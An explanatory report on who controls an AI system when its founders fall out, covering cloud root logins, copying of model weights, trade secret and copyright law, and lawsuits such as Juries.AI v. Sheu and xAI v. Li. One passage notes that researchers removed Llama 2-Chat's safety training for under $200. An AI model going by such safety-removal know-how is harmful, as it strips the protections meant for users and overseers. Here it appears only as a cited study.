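# Who controls an AI system when its creators fall out

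## What does it take to control an AI system?

On 31 October 2025 Juries.AI, a start-up whose software simulates jurors for trial lawyers, dismissed its co-founder Vincent Sheu, who managed its Amazon cloud account. The company had the right to make decisions about the account, but according to its chief executive's sworn statement in *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Sheu then restricted the company's access to it.

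In a dispute between its creators, an AI system means a trained model and everything that keeps it working and makes it available to users. Legal control is the right to decide what happens to the system, and it comes from ownership, contract, company law or a court order. Practical control is the ability to carry out a decision now, with or without the right to do so. A control point is anything that lets its holder run, copy, change, publish or stop a model, such as a login, a licence, a server or a board vote. Without a dispute, nobody needs these distinctions, because the people with the right to decide either have the passwords or can ask for them.

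*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes much the same distinction in economics, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. Its example is a company whose shareholders barely control the board, whose board may be controlled by the top executives, and whose executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In the paper's model, real authority depends on knowledge. A superior learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. When she knows enough, she picks the project she likes best. When only he does, she accepts his proposal because she might choose something worse herself, so he in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. If a board understands one technical choice in four and its chief engineer understands four in five,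 the engineer in effect makes 60 per cent of those choices, even though the board has formal authority over all of them.

The superior in that model can still overrule her subordinate whenever she wants, but a company that has lost its login has no such power, even if its directors are well informed. Disputes over AI tend to involve both a lack of knowledge and a lack of access, since the engineer who understands the system is often the person who set up its accounts.

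### The parts of a working system

The weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are the central part of an AI system. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given suitable software and hardware. But weights alone are not enough to serve customers, and each of the other parts likewise lets its holder do some things independently but not others.

| Part | What its holder can do alone | What its holder still needs |
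|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model, hand it to others, delete his own copy | Software and hardware to run it, people who can adapt it |
| Code | Study the system, rebuild the product around another model | Weights, or the data and computing to train new ones |
| Training data | Withhold it, or pass it to a rival | Code, computing and staff, and often the supplier's permission |
| Computing | Cut off the service | A model to run, and usually a contractual ground for cutting anyone off |
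| Accounts and keys | Lock others out, download stored files, replace or shut down the running model | Someone to pay the bills, and knowledge of the system |
| Brand and distribution | Send users to another service, or to none | A working model behind the name |
| Skilled staff | Refuse to work, leave, rebuild elsewhere from what they know | Money, computing, and weights or data that they may lawfully use |

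Keys can give their holders more control than people expect. In *Justm2j LLC v. Brewer* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the plaintiff alleged that the defendants had used a publishing key of Opentensor, the organisation behind the Bittensor blockchain network, to upload a malicious version of its software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The upload used the version number 6.12.2, which blocked the genuine 6.12.2, and users who downloaded that version before 2 July 2024 received the malicious one. If the allegation is true, one key was enough to distribute software to those users under the project's own name.

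Staff are the one part that nobody can own. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes how institutional investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi curtailed the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the company but had lost a sizeable portion of it. Rajan and Zingales attribute this to specialisation, because colleagues and clients had grown used to working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him. They add that a firm can make it harder for a group to leave with a product by having employees market new products under its umbrella brand. In AI, the cost of training also makes leaving harder. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to an estimate in the *International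 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, so a team that leaves without the weights needs a rich backer to replace them.

### Five powers over a model

Holding a part matters because of what it allows someone to do to the model, and that comes down to five powers:

- To run a model is to give it inputs and get its outputs back.
- To copy it is to make a second file of the weights that works without the first.
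- To change it is to alter how it behaves, through further training, through new instructions or filters around it, or by swapping in another version.
- To publish it is to put it within other people's reach, as a download or as a service.
- To stop it is to end its answers, for one user or for everyone.

Different people can hold different powers over the same model. A customer who uses a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, can run it for as long as the host allows. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, which gives them part of the power to change it under the host's supervision. Someone who has the weights can run, copy, change and publish the model without asking anybody, but can stop only their own copy.

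Changing a model is cheap for anyone who has its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A founder who leaves with the weights can therefore also remove any limits his former colleagues built into the model.

### Why a stop is reversible and a copy is not

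A hosted model can be stopped quickly because one party controls all the machines that run it. An engineer with the right login can revoke the access keys or shut down the servers, and users stop getting replies within minutes. The host also has milder options. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating the safety filters, revoking access and monitoring patterns of use alongside a full shutdown. Even a full shutdown leaves the weights in storage, so anyone with the right login can start the servers again.

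A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in roughly 19 minutes. Copying can't be reversed, because the new file works just as well after the original is gone. Toh and Jain therefore count all of the host's means of controlling that copy as lost. For published weights, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect people who already have it. Developers can also watermark weights so that they can recognise a copy even after someone has modified it, a technique that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers. A watermark may help an owner prove in court where a file came from, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running the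 file.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accidentally leaked source code, but no model weights, in March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update to the company's programming tool, Claude Code, included a file that pointed to an archive of the tool's full source, nearly 2,000 files. Within hours, other people had mirrored the code across GitHub. Anthropic's control of the storage that held the archive gave it no control over these copies.

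A court can repair a wrongful shutdown by ordering a restart and compensation for the lost days. It can also order a person to delete his copy of the system, but it has no sure way of checking every drive he might own.

### Where the right to decide comes from

Ownership is the clearest source of legal control. A company generally owns the copyright in code that its employees write as part of their jobs. The law is less settled on how far copyright covers weights, so companies also rely on trade secret law. It protects valuable information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes its weights loses this protection for them.

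A licence lets other people use something without transferring ownership to them. Meta, for example, lets people download its Llama models under restrictive conditions. If a user breaks those conditions, Meta has a legal claim against them, but their copy keeps working in the meantime.

Whether a company or its founder owns the founder's work often depends on an employment contract that assigns inventions, which gives the company whatever the employee creates in the job. Without one, a founder may still own what he wrote before the company existed. Such a contract can also cover access. The one Sheu signed required him to hand over logins and passwords when he left.

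The board holds most of the authority inside the company. Shareholders elect the directors and have the final say on a few matters, such as mergers, while the board decides most of the rest or delegates it. The board acts by vote, so a single director has no authority to give orders alone. The board also needs people to carry out its decisions, as OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023, when the chief executive it had dismissed was back within five days.

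The directors of a charity must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, even if they unanimously prefer another use, and in the United States a state attorney general can go to court if they do not. The directors of a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company, have a looser duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Founding documents may also set out an AI system's intended oversight structure, meaning the people or body with the last word on the system, but being named there does not give anyone the passwords needed to access it.

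### Whatever the contract left open

Founders cannot write a contract that covers every future decision. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on that fact. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights of control, which cover every aspect of an asset that its owner has not given away by contract. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it. For an AI system, the decision left out of the contract might be whether to publish the weights, or whether to train a successor on a customer's records.

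In their formal model, two managers sign a contract at date 0, and each then makes investments in the relationship that the contract cannot specify. At date 1 the unforeseen decision comes up. Both sides can now see the options and bargain without cost, so they reach an efficient decision whoever owns the press. Ownership does change how they split the profit. A printer who can refuse the extra run gets more of the profit from it, and that prospect distorts how much each side invests at the start.

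All of this assumes that an owner can exercise his rights. Grossman and Hart say that they do not distinguish between ownership and control, and the owner in their model has "the right and power" to choose. In a footnote, they quote the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that the rights of ownership were substantially the same as those of possession. In a lockout, ownership and possession differ because the person with the login can refuse the owner, who cannot force him to comply until a court acts.

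That refusal is worth more the longer a court order takes. Suppose an outage costs a company $10,000 a day and an order takes 20 days. A holder with no right to the system can ask for anything less than $200,000 plus the legal costs the company would save, and the company will still lose less by paying than by waiting. If the order takes two days, the outage adds only $20,000 to what he can ask. In either case, a court may later award damages against him.

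The ease of copying weights further weakens the owner's position. An owner who recovers a set of weights may leave an identical set with the other side, whereas recovering a printing press also takes it away from them.

### A company with three founders

Halyard, an invented company, sells a model that reads insurance claims. Ruth is chief executive, Omar built the infrastructure and Ines trained the model. Each has one of the three board seats. Ruth owns 40 per cent of the shares, and Omar and Ines own 30 per cent each. Omar opened the company's Amazon cloud account, so he has the root user login, which gives him full power over the account. Access to that login depends on one email address and usually a second authentication device.

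| Control point | Who has the right to decide | Who can act today |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Any two of the three directors | Any two of the three directors |
| Cloud account | The company | Omar, with his email address and phone |
| Weights | The company | Omar, in cloud storage; Ines, on a workstation at home |
| Code | The company, except for early training code that Ines wrote before it existed and never assigned | Omar, who administers the repository; Ines, who has a full copy |
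| Training data | An insurer, which licenses it to the company | Omar, in cloud storage |
| Domain name and bank account | The company | Ruth |
| Four engineers | Each engineer; the company can only employ them | Ines, whom three of them would follow |

On a Monday morning Ruth and Ines vote to dismiss Omar. His authority as an officer ends at once, but he is still logged in. He also remains a shareholder, and he remains a director because under the usual American rule a board cannot remove one of its own members.

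Until somebody takes that login from him, Omar has all five powers. He can keep the model running, download the weights within hours, swap in an older version, post the file on a public site or shut the service down. Much of this would breach his contract, and some of it might break computer-fraud law. That may well deter him, but he still has the access to do it. He lacks customers and money, since users arrive through Ruth's domain and the company's card pays for the servers.

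Ruth can do almost nothing to the model itself. She can point the domain at a holding page, so most customers will think the service has stopped. She can cancel the card, but the cloud provider may then suspend the account with the company's data inside it. Otherwise she can hire a lawyer and wait.

The company now depends on Ines. With her copies of the weights and the code, she can probably have the model running at another provider by the evening, and Ruth can send the customers there. They would not have the training data or any records stored only in the old account, and they could not take back whatever Omar downloaded that morning. But Ines might ask for another ten per cent of the shares before she uploads anything. The company owns the weights on her workstation and could sue for them, but it would lose revenue every day during the lawsuit, and its claim to her early code is weak.

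If Ruth and Omar had dismissed Ines instead, Omar would have closed her accounts in minutes and customers would have noticed nothing that day. Over the following months, three engineers would have left to join her, and the company would have been suing over the weights on her workstation while negotiating for the rights to code she had never assigned to it.

If Omar and Ines had dismissed Ruth, they would have had a working model, but Ruth would still have controlled its web address and its money. The bank could determine who controlled the money from the board's minutes and its own record of who may sign for the company. In the case where Omar was dismissed, the cloud provider had only his email address to work from.

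## What happens when one founder holds the cloud account?

Every account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing subsidiary, starts with a root user login like the one Omar had at Halyard. That login uses the email address and password entered at sign-up. AWS also requires that address to recover the account, so any recovery message for Halyard's account goes to Omar, even if he has left the company.

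### Logins above and below the founder

The root user normally sets up administrators for daily work. An administrator with full permissions has all five powers over a model in the account but can't remove the root user, who can remove any administrator at any time. According to AWS's *Update the root user email address*, changing the root address of a standalone account requires signing in as the root user and entering the current password. If Ruth had had an administrator's login, she could have copied Halyard's weights to another provider that Monday, but only until Omar deleted her login.

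A second authentication factor, often a code from a phone, protects the account against a stolen password. If the phone belongs to a founder the company has just dismissed, the company can't log in even if it knows the password.

A company with several AWS accounts can group them under a parent, which Amazon calls the management account and which is billed for all of them. A user with the right permissions in the parent can change the root email address of any account below it. AWS sends a one-time code to the new address and doesn't require the old password. A company that controls the parent can therefore replace a founder's address as the root address of a member account. The parent itself follows the same rule as a standalone account, so a founder with the parent's root login is in a much stronger position.

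Amazon also has a procedure for transferring an account to another owner, but AWS says customers need the root user's email address and password to use it. AWS (2024) consents in advance to most transfers between legal entities, on conditions such as a zero balance. Under those terms, the old owner transfers the account by changing the root credentials to ones that the new owner controls. That works well for the sale of a business, where the old owner wants to cooperate. In a comment below the instructions, one customer described failing to change the root email address after the person who held the login had left the company. Another reported that an Amazon sales representative had ruled out a transfer and told them to open a new account, move all the data by hand and close the old one. A few anonymous comments can't show how common these problems are.

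### Paying without holding the login

Halyard's card paid for the servers, but that gave Ruth no way into them. Amazon has offered a similar separation to resellers since 19 November 2025, letting them take over a customer's bill while the customer keeps full control of its management account (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Transfer billing management to external accounts* adds that either side can withdraw at any time, with effect from the end of that month or the next. The payer can threaten to stop paying, but it can't log in and shut down a server. However, the customer can no longer track its balance of credits on Amazon's billing page.

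Resellers previously protected themselves by keeping the root login. A reseller buys computing from Amazon and bills its own customers for it, so it still owes Amazon if a customer doesn't pay. SoftwareOne says it requires ownership of the root account for this reason. Bytes, another reseller, doesn't want to be locked out of a billing account it is financially and legally responsible for. The distributor TD SYNNEX's (2025) agreements with Amazon require it to keep root access to paying accounts, and it says it uses this access only for tasks that require it.

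Under AWS's guide for distributors' customers, the distributor holds the root login of the paying account, and the customer holds the root logins of the accounts beneath it. The paying account can change the root email addresses of those accounts, so the customer's logins are probably less secure against the distributor than this division suggests. SoftwareOne reports that Amazon is phasing out these older models now that it offers the separate billing arrangement.

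When a start-up buys cloud services through a reseller, the reseller can be the one paying Amazon, while the start-up owns the models and data and its technical founder administers them. If that founder locks the other founders out, a reseller with the parent account's root login could let them back in, but it would first have to decide whose instructions to follow.

### Juries.AI and its technical co-founder

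Juries.AI had no such outsider. Elizabeth Parikh, its chief executive, and Vincent Sheu founded the company in April 2025, and Sheu oversaw product development. He controlled an Amazon account with more than $190,000 in computing credits and an account at Brex, a financial services firm, with more than $400,000 of the company's money. These facts, like most of what follows, come from Parikh's sworn declaration. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it before hearing from Sheu.

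The company dismissed Sheu on 31 October, citing his performance. Legaltech News' *Co-Founders of Juries.AI Startup Reach Settlement to End Trade Secrets Dispute* (2026) places the dismissal on the eve of a funding round that valued the business at $25 million. The termination letter gave him five days to return documents and confidential information. According to Parikh, Sheu refused to sign the letter, restricted the company's access to the Amazon and Brex accounts and kept his own access to its confidential files. In phone calls on 7 and 12 November, he refused the company's requests and said he believed Juries.AI should be terminated.

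Juries.AI sued on 24 November, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman issued a temporary restraining order the next day. She barred Sheu from using or disclosing the company's confidential information and from destroying evidence. She also gave him three things to do:

- return all of the company's property and information within 48 hours of receiving the order;
- transfer two-factor authentication to Parikh, or switch it off so that she could log in without him;
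- sign whatever documents were needed to give the company back control of its accounts.

American courts are more willing to forbid something than to order someone to do it. To get the bans, Juries.AI had to show that it would probably win its trade secret claim, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order. To make Sheu act, it had to show that the law and the facts clearly favoured it. Freeman found that the company had met this higher standard with specific facts that, "if true", would clearly favour it. She had heard only one account of those facts, so she limited the order to two weeks and told Sheu to appear on 4 December to argue against extending it.

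Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025) reported that Freeman entered a final judgment on 19 December, which both sides had proposed that day. It permanently bars Sheu from using the proprietary information he had accessed, dismisses the suit, and prevents the company from bringing the same claims again. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, according to the Daily Journal's *Juries.ai settles trade secrets suit with co-founder in weeks* (2026), and Sheu stayed on as an adviser. That role seems inconsistent with the claim that he wanted the company closed, but no court tested Parikh's account against his.

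### Twenty-eight days

The order came 25 days after the dismissal. If Sheu received it on 26 November, the last day for the company to file proof of delivery, he had until 28 November to comply. The company may have had restricted access for up to 28 days, though the order does not include the date the restriction began. Juries.AI spent the first 24 days on the letter, the calls and preparing its case, and the order came one day after the complaint. If the company had sued on 6 November, just after the letter's deadline, the same timetable would have required the return of its accounts by about 10 November.

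A start-up can lose a lot in four weeks. That period probably includes a payday, and Juries.AI had $400,000 of its cash in an account it could not use freely. Freeman accepted that Sheu had interfered with accounts the company needed for daily operations, and that it risked losing customers and sales. Someone with the root login can also use up the credits or delete the stored files. Damages can replace credits, but if no other copy of the data existed, Juries.AI would have to repeat its interviews with more than eighty potential jurors. Investors about to put money into the company might also reasonably wait to see whether it still had a product.

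### When both sides claim to run the company

Nothing in Freeman's order suggests that Sheu claimed to be in charge of Juries.AI, but Jacob Stine made that claim about his company in *Implicit Conversions, Inc. v. Jacob Stine, et al* (2024), another case from the same court. Implicit Conversions makes software that runs old video games on new consoles. Stine, its chief technology officer, and Robin Lavallee, its chief executive, held 4,250,000 shares each and were its only directors.

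Lavallee dismissed Stine on 14 June 2024, and the company disabled his access. The same day, someone restored it using the login of Stine's wife, Juanita Traver Stine, who administered human resources. Her login was also used to remove Lavallee as email administrator, suspend his account and strip other executives of their administrative rights. Stine emailed all the staff that he had blocked Lavallee. A day later he wrote that he had let Lavallee back in.

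Stine had agreed that the company could buy back his unearned shares if he left. On 17 June it bought back 2,656,250 of them for $26.57, which left him with 1,593,750. Lavallee then used his majority to remove Stine from the board. Three days later Stine and another shareholder, claiming that they held the majority, signed a document replacing Lavallee on the board with Traver Stine and the other shareholder. The new board named Stine interim chief executive, and his lawyer told employees to hand over access to the company's systems.

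Stine also had one of the company's three data centres in his house, with a complete set of its source code. Implicit Conversions could not change the passwords there remotely, so it took its other two data centres offline for a time to protect them.

Judge Rita Lin refused the company's request for a temporary restraining order because the company had not shown an emergency that justified acting before the other side could respond. She did not base the refusal on the rival boards. By then Lavallee had his access back, and the company had again shut Stine out of the systems it could reach.

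On 6 September, 84 days after the dismissal, Judge William Orrick granted a preliminary injunction barring the couple from accessing the company's systems and from using or disclosing its confidential information. He found the argument about the board weak, because Stine's contract allowed notice of the share purchase by email and Stine did not deny receiving the email on 17 June. Orrick also ruled that the argument hardly mattered to the computer-fraud claim, because a director's right to inspect company records for a proper purpose does not allow him to take and delete files after the company has withdrawn his access.

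But Orrick did not order Stine to return the equipment. He reasoned that Stine might still win the case and that the machine in Stine's house seemed to be partly his personal computer. The company had also already disconnected it from the other data centres. Here the dispute over authority did hurt Implicit Conversions, because a founder who may turn out to be the rightful chief executive has a better reason to keep the hardware for now.

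In *Saffron Rewards, Inc. v. Rossie* (2022), the same court refused emergency relief, although its ruling mentions no rival board. Saffron, a reward-card start-up, alleged that its co-founder Alex Rossie had made himself the sole owner and administrator of its software development, communications and finance accounts. Rossie stopped working for Saffron on 23 February 2022 and left its board on 29 April. Saffron sued on 4 May but did not request a restraining order until 11 July. The judge refused the next day because Saffron had waited more than two months and could hardly claim that it needed an order before Rossie could answer.

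| Company | Founder stopped work | Request for an emergency order | First order against the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juries.AI | 31 October 2025 | Judge granted it within a day | Day 25 |
| Implicit Conversions | 14 June 2024 | Judge refused it | Day 84 |
| Saffron Rewards | 23 February 2022 | Judge refused it within a day | None by day 139 |

These cases suggest that urgency matters more than a dispute over authority when a company asks for an emergency order, though three cases from one court are thin evidence. The question of who runs the company, by contrast, can go to trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery if the company is incorporated there, as both Juries.AI and Implicit Conversions are. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) decided a dispute over Teliporter (US) Inc. on 27 February 2026, four days after the final submission. In *Ami Shafrir Berg v. Shai Bar-Lavi and Saul Bienenfeld*, Will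 (2026) decided who controlled Tracki, Inc. on 27 March. Both cases date from 2025, so they must have taken at least 58 and 86 days, which is fast for a trial but a long time for a company to be without its servers.

A judge can impose a temporary arrangement until trial. In a filing on Docket Alarm from a dispute over the online legal service Rocket Lawyer, a party requests such an order to keep a removed chief executive from exercising authority until the court rules on his removal. The law firm Procopio says that without one, a removed executive may keep his administrator logins, dispute the board meeting and tell the bank that control is contested, and that the bank often then freezes the account until it is certain who is in charge.

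### How to prevent a lockout

The cheapest precaution is to use a company-owned email address for the account's root user. AWS advises business customers to use a shared mailbox or distribution list instead of an individual's address. Wharton Computing (2024), at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, gives each account its own address and forwards the mail to a list restricted to one team. This arrangement gives the company's email administrator more power. Implicit Conversions, for example, lost control of its email within hours. A second email administrator reduces that risk but adds another login that somebody could misuse, as happened with Traver Stine's.

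Founders may soon have to watch for a different mistake, which is opening the company's AWS account with a personal login. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* describes a new way to sign up, so far available to a limited number of customers, that accepts a user's existing Google, GitHub or Apple login. A founder who signs up with his personal GitHub account ties the company's servers to a login that he will keep when he leaves.

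Two founders can also split the root login, so that one has the password, the other has the second factor, and neither can use the login alone. AWS recommends this split between a customer and a reseller, and SoftwareOne's *Root Account Vault* applies the same idea inside one firm, with separate vaults under different teams. But either founder can then block a task that requires the root login, and so can a lost phone. Such tasks are rare, so a company can usually live with a deadlock for a few weeks if both founders also have administrator logins. They should also share the root mailbox, since its holder could try to reset the password.

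A parent account lets the company recover the accounts that its engineers use, but it adds administration and creates one very powerful login to protect. The company can give that login to an outsider. DoiT, a reseller, keeps its customers' root credentials in a vault that only a specific group of its employees can open, and returns them if the customer leaves. AWS's *Best practices* recommends removing the reseller's second-factor devices when a reseller hands over a root login. An outside holder would have helped Ruth, who had a clear board vote to show. It would have helped Lavallee less, because a cautious firm that receives contradictory instructions from two boards may wait for a court, as Procopio's banks do.

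The Office of the Public Guardian's *AWS Root Account Access* describes precautions at a British public body. Selected staff can take on an emergency role without using the root login, the instructions for the second factor are in a shared password manager, and any root login triggers alerts. Alerts take some effort to set up, and they can warn a company only after a founder has logged in.

Keeping a second copy of the weights, code and data in an account that another founder controls makes a lockout far less damaging, though it doesn't prevent one. Storing a 140-gigabyte model costs a few dollars a month, but someone could leak or take the extra copy, so the company must protect it as carefully as the first. Ines's workstation served this purpose at Halyard by accident, which is why she could ask for more shares.

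Most of these changes need the cooperation of whoever holds the root login. Transferring the login takes a few minutes while the founders are on good terms. If the company first asks for it in the week before dismissing the founder who holds it, that founder may guess that the dismissal is coming.

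## What can a court do when a departing creator takes the technology?

A second copy of the weights helps a company survive a lockout, but a departing founder may also have a copy. The company needs a legal right that covers that copy to get it back or to stop the founder from using it. Juries.AI relied on trade secret law to get its order against Sheu. Other AI companies have also relied on trade secret law, because the alternatives are narrower or less certain.

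### Which rights cover a model

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, quotes the relevant parts in its *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li. Under the Act, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The owner must also prove that someone misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from theft, deception or a breach of confidence, or by disclosing or using it after obtaining it improperly.

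Unpublished weights fit this definition well. What counts as reasonable secrecy depends on the company, but it doesn't have to be perfect. xAI listed background checks, security training, encrypted laptops, a security team and a confidentiality agreement for every employee. By its own account, it took 17 days to notice that Li had uploaded its files, but a judge still found its evidence strong enough for an emergency order. A start-up probably needs much less, but it would struggle to show reasonable secrecy if its weights were on a founder's home computer and the founder had never promised to keep them confidential.

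The owner also has to say what the secret is. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler writes that in the xAI cases, the company replaced general references to code and infrastructure with a list that included Grok's source code, its training methods, the design of its computing clusters and its plans for data centres. She also cites the law professor John Villasenor, who warns that a company can't simply allege that whatever its algorithm is doing is a secret.

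Copyright protects code even if it isn't secret, and it applies to anyone who copies the code, not only former employees. But as *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) explains, it covers the program and not the mathematical method behind it. An engineer who writes new code for a training method he remembers probably doesn't infringe copyright, though he may still be using a trade secret.

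Contracts determine who owns the technology. xAI's employees sign an agreement covering confidential information and the assignment of inventions. It requires them to return and delete company files when they leave, supply logins, and let the company check their personal systems. They also agree that a breach would cause irreparable injury, though a judge can disagree.

| Right | What it covers | Whom it binds | Effect of publication |
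|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Weights, data, code and methods | Anyone who knows, or should know, that the secret came from a wrong | Can end the protection |
| Copyright in code | The program as written | Anyone who copies it | None |
| Copyright in weights | Uncertain | Anyone who copies them, if it exists | None |
| Employment contract | Whatever the contract lists | The person who signed it | Depends on the contract |

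### Can anyone hold copyright in weights?

Copyright would matter most after somebody published the weights, when they are no longer secret and the people downloading them have signed no contract with the company. It would also give the company a quick remedy, since hosting sites usually remove a file when they receive a copyright notice, without waiting for a court order. Meta sent such notices in March 2023 to have unofficial copies of its Llama model removed. Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices, according to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

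Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify for copyright. American law requires a human author, and they argue that weights come out of an automated process. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but an algorithm sets each of the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly about prompts in its 2023 guidance. It compared them to instructions for a commissioned artist, so a person who only types a prompt is not the author of the resulting picture. Even if developers could show authorship, Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably functional, and copyright doesn't protect the functional parts of a work.

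Developers can reply that choosing the data, the algorithm and the settings is creative work. A camera also records its image automatically, yet the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* leaves open whether a developer's choices are enough for authorship. It also suggests that the weights could instead count as a compressed copy of the training set, or as a work derived from it, and so share whatever copyright the training set has.

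That argument is dangerous for the companies that might use it, because if the weights contain a copy of the training data, the writers and artists whose work is in that data also have a claim to the weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies tend to tell courts that models rarely or never store such copies.

The leading American ruling on AI authorship does not settle whether a developer can claim copyright in a model's weights. On 18 March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Stephen Thaler could not register a picture whose listed author was his "Creativity Machine". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the human authorship requirement in place, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made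 and used the machine, and a developer who claimed copyright in weights would be making much the same argument. The appeals court did not consider it because Thaler had waived it at the Copyright Office, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*.

A Chinese court has ruled directly on the use of another company's model parameters. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' faces into cartoon characters, and it sued the company Yiruike over a similar effect in another app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on 31 March 2025 that Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model without permission. It protected them under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The court reasoned that Douyin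 had invested resources in them and gained a commercial advantage as a result.

In the United States, copyright in weights looks like a weak basis for a lawsuit. Once weights are public, a company may have few enforceable rights against the people who download them, so it needs to stop the person who took them before he shares them.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and worked on training Grok. The company alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. That was the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and on 1 August he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

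xAI found the upload on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs, and demanded the files back the same day. It says that Li came to meetings on 14 and 15 August with a criminal defence lawyer and admitted, partly in a handwritten statement, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. According to xAI, however, he left out the password for the account that held the files, which he had changed a week earlier, and his lawyer said he did not remember it. xAI sued on 28 August.

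Judge Rita Lin, who had refused Implicit Conversions an emergency order the year before, granted xAI's request on 2 September, five days after the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that there would be an order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to do the following:

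- give up control of his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information;
- list every place where he had kept that information;
- supply his passwords, and help xAI to reset any that he said he had forgotten.

The order also barred Li from possessing, using or passing on xAI's confidential information. Until xAI confirmed that all the information he had was deleted, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, in any role, or discuss generative AI with their staff. For an engineer in his field, this was close to a ban on working.

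A criminal investigation made the rest of the order harder to carry out. According to Li's filings, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and had seized phones, computers and a flash drive, so he could not hand those over. He also objected that listing his accounts could incriminate him, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Lin ruled on 9 September that he had to sit for questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. The bans on using the files and working for competitors did not appear to raise the same problem, so they applied from the start, but xAI still had to fight for information to help it find the files.

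OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never started work there. The timing of the withdrawal is unclear. OpenAI said in a court filing that it made the offer on 28 July, three days after the alleged copying, and revoked it shortly after Li accepted. Tishler places the withdrawal after the restraining order.

The September order is based on a preliminary view of the evidence and is not a verdict that Li stole anything. Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for 2 December 2025. xAI's case against Li is separate from its suit against OpenAI, so the dismissal of the OpenAI suit did not decide the claims against him.

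### Why the claim against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, in a case separate from Musk's own suit over OpenAI's founding purpose. It alleged that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Besides Li, the main figure was an engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, who had allegedly copied source code to a personal device. Both men had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI replied that the complaint did not allege that it had acquired, used or even known about the secrets.

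Lin agreed and dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. xAI's allegations described what its employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her as saying that "mere possession of trade secrets" does not amount to misappropriation. She acknowledged that several people had taken information at around the same time and that two of them had talked to the same recruiter, but she did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged them.

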